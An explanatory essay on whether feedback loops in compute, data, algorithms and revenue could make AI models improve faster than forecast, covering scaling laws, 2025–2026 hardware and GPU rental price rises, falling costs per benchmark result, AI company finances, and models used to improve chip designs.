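# Feedback Loops in Data, Compute and Algorithms: Could Predictive Models Improve Faster Than Forecast, and Where Do Returns Decline?

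## What makes a predictive model improve, and how could it beat a forecast?

A predictive model is a system fitted to past data that estimates something not yet known, such as a shop's sales next week or, in a chatbot, the next word of a text. A model improves when its developers give it more computing power, better data or better algorithms. A better model can help supply all three, because it can earn money to buy chips, generate data through its use, and do part of the researchers' work. These are feedback loops, in which a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. They could make a model improve faster than a forecaster would expect from its past progress.

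### Two models and their errors

A shop's demand forecast is a simple example. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which teams predicted the daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products across ten American stores. They had 1,941 days of past sales, along with prices, promotions and special events, and had to forecast the next 28 days, which the organisers kept hidden until the end.

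The simplest measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the mean absolute error. If a baker forecasts sales of 12, 8 and 10 loaves over three days and sells 10, 9 and 10, the errors are 2, 1 and 0, an average of one loaf a day. This measure is too crude for thousands of products, because an error of ten matters more for an item that sells five a day than for one that sells five hundred. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) compares several alternatives, including the organisers' official measure, which squares the errors, scales them for each product and gives more weight to products with higher dollar sales. The winning entry beat the best standard benchmark by 22.4% on the official measure, according to *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021).

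A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. A chatbot writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

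In both cases, developers have to score the model on data they kept out of training, because a model that had only memorised its examples would otherwise look perfect.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the diminishing returns to AI investment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, puts the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so training GPT-4 on a single H100 would have taken more than 600 years.

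Data are the examples used in training to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. What the examples contain matters as well as how many there are. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the language model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to those of its competitor Grok 4 on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to pruning the data, removing duplicates and selecting examples carefully.

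An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and here the word covers a model's design and training method. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles the efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halved roughly every eight months.

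Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Forethought's essay calculates that if training compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third, effective compute grows twelvefold. The measure is convenient, but *GATE* acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, leaves out the supply and quality of data, and cannot capture improvements that help large models more than small ones.

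### The learning curve

More input lowers a model's error along a curve that has much the same shape in many fields:

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training records. The floor is the irreducible error, which remains however much data the developers add. The second term is the reducible error. Its starting size depends on a, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

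If a model has an error floor of 0.10, a reducible error of 0.10 at one million records, and b = 0.3, increasing the data to ten million records multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.501.

| Records | Total error | Reducible error | Error removed per extra million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.200 | 0.100 | |
| 10 million | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.0055 |
| 100 million | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.00028 |
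| 1 billion | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.000014 |

The last column shows the average marginal return over each step, where marginal return is the extra improvement from one more unit of an input. It falls about twentyfold from one row to the next.

Economists describe the same relation with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of reducible error to data is −b, so 1% more data removes about 0.3% of reducible error. Total error falls by a smaller percentage because it includes a fixed floor. Adding 1% more data lowers total error by 0.15% at one million records and by 0.06% at a hundred million.

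An exponent of 0.3 is realistic, though on the high side. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on larger and larger subsets of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponents mostly fell between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Two translation models of fixed size had exponents of 0.30 and 0.36. Halving the reducible error takes about ten times the data with an exponent of 0.3, and about 20,000 times the data with an exponent of 0.07.

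Hestness and colleagues also described the two ends of the curve. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and with enough data, its error flattens out near the floor. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) applies the same three-part curve to a medical problem, so the pattern is not limited to language or images.

In the 2017 experiments, better model designs lowered a but left b unchanged. Still, in the example above, a new algorithm that halved a would improve the model as much as ten times the data would.

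A scaling law is a fitted curve of this kind, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. The best-known version for language models adds up two shortfalls:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A small N leaves the model too simple for the text, and a small D gives it too few examples. E is the floor, usually understood as the entropy of natural text (*Fast and Simplex*, 2025), which is the unpredictability that remains because a sentence can continue in more than one way.

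Researchers at DeepMind estimated this formula in 2022 from more than 400 training runs and used the results to design the Chinchilla model. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and estimated a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best fit too early. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the revised formula puts the loss about 0.16 above the floor, while the original puts it about 0.23 above. The two fits therefore give substantially different estimates of how much improvement is left.

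This uncertainty is hard to remove. *Skaling* (2026) notes that the data constrain the floor only weakly, because the other coefficients can compensate for a change in it. There is also no agreed theory that would supply the right numbers. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces the curve to two statistical properties of text, but cites experiments in which power laws appeared in data without such structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

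### Returns per unit and progress per year

Suppose the number of records in the table grows tenfold every year, so that each row is one year. The marginal return still falls sharply, but the reducible error halves every year. In general, if an input grows by a factor g each year, the reducible error is multiplied by a constant factor, g^(−b), each year. Exponential growth in the input therefore offsets the diminishing returns for as long as someone can pay for it.

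Forethought's essay draws the same contrast for language models. GPT-3 was a clear advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each took about 70 times the compute of the one before. The essay concludes that AI progress is impressive for the time it has taken, even if not for the resources it has used.

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. To track progress over many years, Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks according to the index's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ten more points of capability can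 lift the expected score from 25% to 72% on a benchmark with a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on an equally difficult one with a shallow slope.

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that it can overrate models whose developers have optimised for the tests.

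On this scale, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the September 2024 debut of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) compares this linear progress with exponential growth in inputs, with training compute growing by a factor of five a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. If these trends continue, training costs will rise by about 9% for each additional point.

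### How a trend forecast can fall short

The simplest forecast extends a past trend, assuming that inputs will keep growing at their past rate. Suppose a forecaster has seen the example model's records double every year. Five more years of doubling would bring 32 times the data and an error of 0.135. But if improvement attracts more data each year, so that the records grow by factors of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the model would have 720 times the data after five years and an error of 0.114. The forecaster expected reaching that error to take nine and a half years.

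A feedback loop alone does not cause this mistake. If a company has always spent the same share of its revenue on data, and each round of spending has brought equal returns, the loop is already part of the past trend, and extending that trend accounts for it. The forecast is too low when the loop strengthens or a new one starts, and too high when a loop weakens. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes how a loop could weaken. Growing revenue and funding let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world total, but once the leading companies hold most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

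Curve fitting adds its own error to a forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that matched the measurements at least as well as a standard fit. When these curves were extended to larger scales, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. More careful fitting does not always help. On an artificial dataset, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed about 75-fold.

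Trends can also break for reasons largely unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures, including the ECI, had sped up relative to a straight line through the data since 2023. Two separate lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Those models came with changes in method, including more training by trial and error and more compute spent on each answer. Extending a straight line would have given the wrong forecast, but the break is weak evidence for any particular feedback loop.

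The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends forecasting a trend by understanding the process that generates it. Epidemiologists do this when they work from how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For predictive models, that means looking at what supplies the inputs that improve them.

### Reinforcing and damping loops

Five loops could raise the growth of a model's inputs:

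- Money: a better model attracts customers and investors, and their money buys compute for the next model.
- Usage data: people who use a model leave records, such as clicks and corrections, that developers can train on.
- Model-made data: developers use one model to produce training examples for another.
- Algorithms: researchers build each new method on the ones they already have.
- Research labour: models write code and run experiments, so the same number of researchers can test more ideas.

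These loops are reinforcing when an improvement makes the next one easier. In a damping loop, an improvement makes the next one harder. Algorithms can go either way, since an earlier discovery may open up new ideas or may use up the easy ones. Spending on compute has a damping side as well: in *GATE*, the cost of each unit rises as the world tries to add more of it at once, because chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand instantly. Progress speeds up by itself only if the reinforcing loops outweigh the diminishing returns, a condition that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

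Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Suppose a 1% more capable model earns 0.5% more revenue, 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute, and 1% more compute raises capability by 0.2%. A 1% gain in capability then produces a further 0.1% gain after one pass through the money loop. Because the elasticities multiply, a single bottleneck can stop the loop. If no more chips are for sale, extra revenue buys no compute, so the product of the elasticities is zero even if the model sells well.

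## Are storage, hardware and cloud computing still getting cheaper?

For decades, the same spending on computers bought more storage and more calculations each year. This strengthened the money loop, because developers could buy more compute even in years when their revenue did not grow. In 2025 and 2026, however, the prices of memory, flash storage, hard drives and rented AI chips rose, largely because of demand from AI. By most estimates, the cost of getting a given answer from a language model kept falling, while the leading developers' total spending grew several-fold a year.

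### Storage

A hard drive stores data as magnetic marks on a spinning disk, so its capacity depends on how many bits fit into a square inch. The first disk drives, in 1956, held 2,000 bits per square inch. That figure had reached 100 billion by the time Scientific American published *Kryder's Law*, a profile of the engineer Mark Kryder.

Kryder's law is a rule of thumb based on this trend. Farrar, in *The Big Data Question*, says it means the cost of disk space halves every year, which would make storage about 1,000 times cheaper in a decade. Real prices fell more slowly. A 26-megabyte drive cost $5,000 in 1980, or about $190 million per terabyte (Farrar's post mistakenly says more than $200,000). Some three decades later, when a one-terabyte drive cost about $50, the price per terabyte had halved about 22 times, or roughly once every year and a half.

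The fall in storage costs then slowed. Disk density has grown by only about 11% a year since around 2010, according to storage specialist David Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR blog, 2026). Rosenthal had warned early on about the consequences (The Register, 2014). People had assumed that if they could afford to store data for a few years, they could afford to store it for ever. This is nearly true if the yearly cost halves every year, because storing a file for ever then costs only twice as much as storing it for the first year. If the yearly cost falls by 13% a year, storing the file for ever costs almost eight times as much as the first year.

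A fall of 13% a year is what disk buyers actually got between 2012 and 2025. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, give these averages for the three main storage media:

| Medium | Cost per terabyte, 2025 | Average yearly fall, 2012–2025 | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | about $66–70 | 17% | 3.7 |
| Hard disk | about $15 | 13% | 5.0 |
| Tape (cartridges only, compressed data) | about $2 | 14% | 4.6 |

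For flash and disk, the two IBM researchers divided the industry's revenue by the capacity it sold, so the figures are industry-wide averages. Disk storage became about six times cheaper over those 13 years, compared with the roughly 8,000 times implied by Kryder's law.

Disk density may start to grow faster again. The DSHR blog reports that in early 2025, after more than 25 years of work, Seagate began shipping large numbers of drives that heat the disk as they write. The heat lets the drives store each bit in a smaller area. Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years.

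Even at the slower pace, cheap storage changed which records companies keep. When storage was expensive, programmers left the century out of dates to save space, and firms stored only what was clearly worth the cost. Farrar argues that as prices collapsed, firms began to keep records worth only a tiny fraction as much. Many of these, such as logs of visitors' clicks, turned out to be useful for prediction. A shop that has kept every till receipt for ten years can fit a demand forecast to them, even if nobody planned one when the shop started. The developer then pays to clean and process the data but not to collect them.

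### Processors

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farrar restates it as the cost of processing halving about every two years, which would reduce the cost 32-fold in a decade.

For AI, the useful measure is computation per dollar, which a new chip improves only if speed rises by a larger factor than price. Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind in training, are about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the A100 (2020), 1 × 10¹⁵ for the H100 (2022) and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for the B200 (2024). At these speeds, an H100 provides more computation per dollar than an A100 if it costs less than about three times as much, and a B200 provides more than an H100 if it costs less than 2.25 times as much.

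Over longer periods, prices have fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of compute. If "six times as fast" compares compound rates, compute became about a third cheaper each year and halved in price roughly every 20 months. Disk storage used to get cheaper faster than processing, but since about 2010 it has got cheaper more slowly.

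Peak speed doesn't measure a chip's memory or its links to other chips, which matter a great deal when a model is serving users. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, an improvement that the price per operation doesn't capture.

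### Renting chips and storing data in the cloud

A cloud provider owns the machines and rents them out, often by the hour. According to Assunção, Calheiros and colleagues (2013) in *Big Data Computing and Clouds*, the main attraction is that a company can pay for machines as it uses them, instead of buying enough for its busiest day and leaving them idle most of the time.

Cloud rental opened large-scale training to small teams. Renting 64 H100s for 30 days at $1.70 per GPU-hour costs about $78,000. Buying them at, say, $25,000 each would cost $1.6 million, not including servers, a building or electricity.

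H100 rents rose, although until late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to drop as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, became available. SemiAnalysis, which also helps AI companies find chips to rent, tracks one-year contracts in *The Great GPU Shortage* by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. IntuitionLabs tracks providers' advertised prices.

| H100 price per hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
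|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks of time (IntuitionLabs) | $5.19, August 2026 | $5.97, October 2026 | +15% |
| Runpod, list price (IntuitionLabs) | $3.29, August 2026 | $3.99, October 2026 | +21% |
| Lambda, list price (IntuitionLabs) | $2.99, 2025 | $3.99, October 2026 | +33% |

All the series in the table rose, but their levels differ because they cover different products. A customer who commits to a year pays much less per hour than one who wants a few days, and advertised prices are often higher than negotiated ones. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

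Advertised rents rose for chips released since 2020 but fell for older ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median rent rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, while it fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. Part of the increase for the newest group comes from changes in which chips providers were listing each month.

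When chips are scarce, a new generation may not make computation cheaper. SemiAnalysis describes customers in early 2026 competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon rented out at short notice. That was about six times the rent on a one-year H100 contract, for a chip with a little over twice the H100's peak speed. The comparison exaggerates the problem because short rentals always cost more than long contracts, but customers who needed chips immediately did not get cheaper computation from the newer model.

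Renting GPUs also became harder for small teams. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Some smaller AI companies signed contracts of more than four years and paid over 20% in advance, so they again had to make much of the fixed investment that renting had let them avoid.

Cloud providers charge for storing data and usually for moving it out, which they call egress. The DSHR blog reports a survey by Wasabi, a cloud storage company, in which about half of the organisations had gone over their storage budgets. They had spent about twice the advertised storage price, with fees making up the difference. Wasabi competes with the big providers, so it has an interest in this finding. To see how fees can add up, suppose a provider charges $20 a month to store a terabyte and $80 to move one out. A team with 100 terabytes would pay $2,000 a month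 for storage and $8,000, or four months of storage, to leave for a cheaper provider.

Transfers take time as well as money. Assunção and colleagues note that with very large datasets it makes more sense to move the computation to the data than the reverse. A team may therefore rent chips from the company that already stores its data, even if another company's chips are cheaper.

### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

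Hard drives were among the first products to run short. In September 2025 the DSHR blog (2025) quoted reports that buyers of high-capacity drives faced waits of more than a year and that Western Digital was raising the price of every drive it sold. Drive makers had apparently added little manufacturing capacity in a decade. AI companies wanted the drives partly to store old data, which they keep to retrain models and to show regulators how they built the models.

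Prices then rose for DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a processor uses it. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Retail prices for storage had also jumped by June. Niall (2026), in *Niall’s virtual diary archives*, compared inflation-adjusted prices every June since 2012 and found that both hard drives and flash drives had more than doubled in price in a year. Hard drives were back to their 2020 price and flash drives to about their 2019 price. The only similar jump in the series followed floods in Thailand and affected only hard drives.

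Lauhoff and Shahidi's averages stop in 2025, before most of the rise, so the long decline they found is consistent with Niall's figures. One year of such increases cancels out about five years of falling disk prices.

AI appears to be the main cause of the price increases, because memory prices were forecast to keep rising even as demand from phones and laptops weakened. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that memory contract prices would rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 and flash prices by 15–20%. AI servers were driving the market, while makers of consumer electronics struggled to absorb the cost. This evidence does not show AI's exact share of the increases. Slow investment by suppliers also contributed, as did server makers, which SemiAnalysis says raised their prices by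 much more than their own costs rose.

Price rises began to ease late in 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecasts that memory prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce lowered its forecast for the industry's 2027 revenue a week later. Some cloud companies had started to cut orders for server memory and flash drives. TrendForce expected other cloud companies to buy the spare memory, leaving its price flat in the second half of 2027, but expected flash to be oversupplied and get cheaper.

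### How success raises the price of inputs

These price rises dampen the money loop. A better model attracts more users, orders for hardware exceed what factories can supply, and the next round of spending buys less computing than it otherwise would have. Between October 2025 and March 2026, H100 rents rose so much that a fixed budget bought 28% fewer hours on a new one-year contract. Repeating GPT-4's training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s at full speed would have cost $9.4 million at the October rent and $13.1 million at the March rent. A real run would cost more because chips never run at full speed throughout.

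The money loop weakens if extra spending pushes up prices. In the earlier example, 1% more revenue bought 1% more compute, and a 1% gain in capability led to a further gain of 0.1% through the loop. If every 1% of extra spending raises prices by 0.4%, it buys only about 0.6% more compute, and the further gain shrinks to 0.06%.

Higher prices can also hold back supply. SemiAnalysis reports that expensive servers lowered the expected profit on new computing clusters in early 2026, and that some operators delayed or abandoned them. This left fewer chips to rent and pushed rental prices up further. Providers who expected more price rises then hurried to buy hardware, which made the shortage worse.

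Rising memory prices can take up much of a budget. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, forecast that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 50% in 2027, while the share going to memory and flash rose from 47% to 68%. On those figures, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. Some of the extra memory spending would buy more memory rather than just cover higher prices, and TrendForce's November forecast was less extreme.

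High prices eventually lead suppliers to build new factories and make buyers more cautious, as the forecasts for flash suggest. High prices are therefore likely to slow the feedback loop most when demand grows faster than suppliers expected, and less a year or more later.

### Hardware prices, the cost of a result and total spending

People who say that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive may be talking about the price of a unit of hardware (such as an hour on an H100), the cost of a given result (such as a correct answer to an exam question), or a company's total spending. In 2026, unit hardware prices and total company spending were rising, while most estimates of the cost of a given result were falling.

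Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach that score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

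That example, at about 80-fold a year, is faster than average because the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year when the level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the subject. Costs fall 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

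The figure reflects several causes. By the authors' comparison with compute, cheaper hardware explains only about a sixth of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins also reduce the cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr noted that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy from investors. Developers may also tune cheap models to do well on well-known tests, in which case the same score would indicate less capability over time.

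Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

The lowest figure comes from Zhu (2026), *The Price of Intelligence*, which covers 3,208 models from 86 providers. The advertised price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, but after adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found a fall of about 52% a year. This probably differs from Roodman and Bye's result partly because they follow the cheapest model at each score, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market. Excluding benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's yearly rate by two-thirds of its size on a logarithmic scale.

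Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

All three quantities can move separately in a single company. Suppose a firm rents H100s to sort customer complaints:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| Documents sorted per chip-hour | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 documents | $1.70 | $0.47 |
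| Documents per month | 10 million | 80 million |
| Chip-hours per month | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Monthly bill | $17,000 | $37,600 |

Renting the hardware costs 38% more in the second year, but a more efficient model cuts the cost of sorting a document by 72%. At that price the firm sorts its emails and call transcripts as well, and its bill more than doubles. The firm also needs 60% more chip-hours, which adds to the demand that raised the rent. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

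The falling cost of a given result helps companies at the frontier less, because they are trying to reach results that no model has reached before. *The Price of Progress* found that running the leading models on benchmarks cost 3 to 18 times more each year, even as older levels of performance became cheap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts the growth in this spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, which outweighs the recent price rises. If all of a company's compute became 38% more expensive in a year, a budget four times as large would still buy 2.9 times as much.

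## Do better models pay for more computing power?

Better models bring in money for more computing power, but sales cover only part of what AI companies spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue almost covered its operating expenses, while OpenAI's covered less than half and investors paid for the rest. Models also add computing power directly, by improving chip designs and the software that runs data centres. So far those gains are small compared with the computing power that money has bought. Power supplies, construction times and the size of the economy limit how long spending can keep growing so fast.

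### From capability to revenue

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom for running language models. The company said it expected more efficient infrastructure to lead to better products, and revenue from those products to pay for the next generation of infrastructure.

Until early 2026, revenue growth was speeding up. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic caused most of the speed-up, as it had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold.

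Growth then slowed at both companies. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still be almost five times as high after a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualised revenue extends a short period's sales to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that OpenAI's version includes a projection of how much customers will use its products. Two months is a short period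 to judge by, and OpenAI says that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales are growing quickly.

Revenue seems to depend on how a model compares with its rivals as well as on what it can do. Forlini's article partly blames OpenAI's flat sales on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, while Google's new model was gaining users. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says Anthropic had a slower summer because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive and users disliked several of Anthropic's own models. A company can therefore lose sales while its models improve, if other companies' models improve faster. Capability is more strongly linked to revenue for one company than for the whole industry, because some of the revenue a company gains comes from its rivals.

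Competition also passes some of the benefit on to customers. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, quarterly revenue would have risen by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

### Who pays for the chips

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year at the end of November |
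| Recent growth | 47% from the second quarter to the third | About 50% from the second quarter to the third, then flat for two months |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | About $130 billion |

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating expenses, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. According to Mowshowitz, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, far larger than the operating loss. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising share value forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares, which produced the larger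 loss. This revaluation did not reduce the money Anthropic could spend on chips.

OpenAI relies much more on investors. Its revenue of $50 billion a year comes to at most about $12.5 billion a quarter, so with a quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, revenue covered less than half of its expenses. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, its reserves would last almost three years. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise.

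Future purchases depend even more on investors' expectations. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate and six times the money it has available, so it can keep these commitments only if sales continue to grow quickly or investors supply more money. Investors were willing to do so in November 2026, when, Landymore reports, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut ever. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that 97% of the shares in the planned offering were new, so nearly all the proceeds would go to the company rather than to earlier shareholders.

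Much of the money ends up with chipmakers. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with about 93% coming from data centres. Nvidia's net profit was $65.3 billion, more than half of its revenue. Many of its customers are the large cloud companies whose capital spending TrendForce expected to grow by half in 2027. These companies can also fund their spending with profits from advertising, shopping and software before AI pays for itself.

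Epoch AI put the growth of total AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year in 2026, or a doubling every seven months. Its November estimate for raw capacity was 2.6-fold. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so its compute could grow as fast as its revenue only if the company took a larger share of the world's chips.

### Models that improve chips and data centres

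Models can also add computing power without any sales. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to write variations of a program, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. One program it produced helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using that program for more than a year before the announcement.

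AlphaEvolve also made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the whole training run by only 1%, because the calculation took up about 5% of the training time.

OpenAI has used its models to improve the circuits inside chips. Engineers describe a circuit in code, which other software turns into a physical layout, so a language model can rewrite the code to make the circuit smaller or faster. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) that a redesigned multiplier in the Jalapeño chip took up about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. In the units that do the chip's arithmetic, the models' changes reduced circuit area by about 13% (vector unit) and 10% (matrix unit). OpenAI confirmed the improvements on manufactured chips.

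In November 2026 OpenAI published results from similar work on AMD's designs. EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026) reports that its models improved parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area, compared with designs that engineers had already optimised. Gains on AMD's next flagship central processor were below 10%.

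These improvements are small compared with the growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which is 3.3-fold a year. If the 14% speedup applied to every AI chip in the world, it would equal about 40 days of that growth. Adding 0.7% to the world's capacity, as AlphaEvolve did to Google's, would equal about two days.

The time saved in design could matter more. OpenAI says it and AMD made about a year's worth of design progress in less than five months. If engineers can repeat this for every generation, chips will improve more between generations or arrive sooner.

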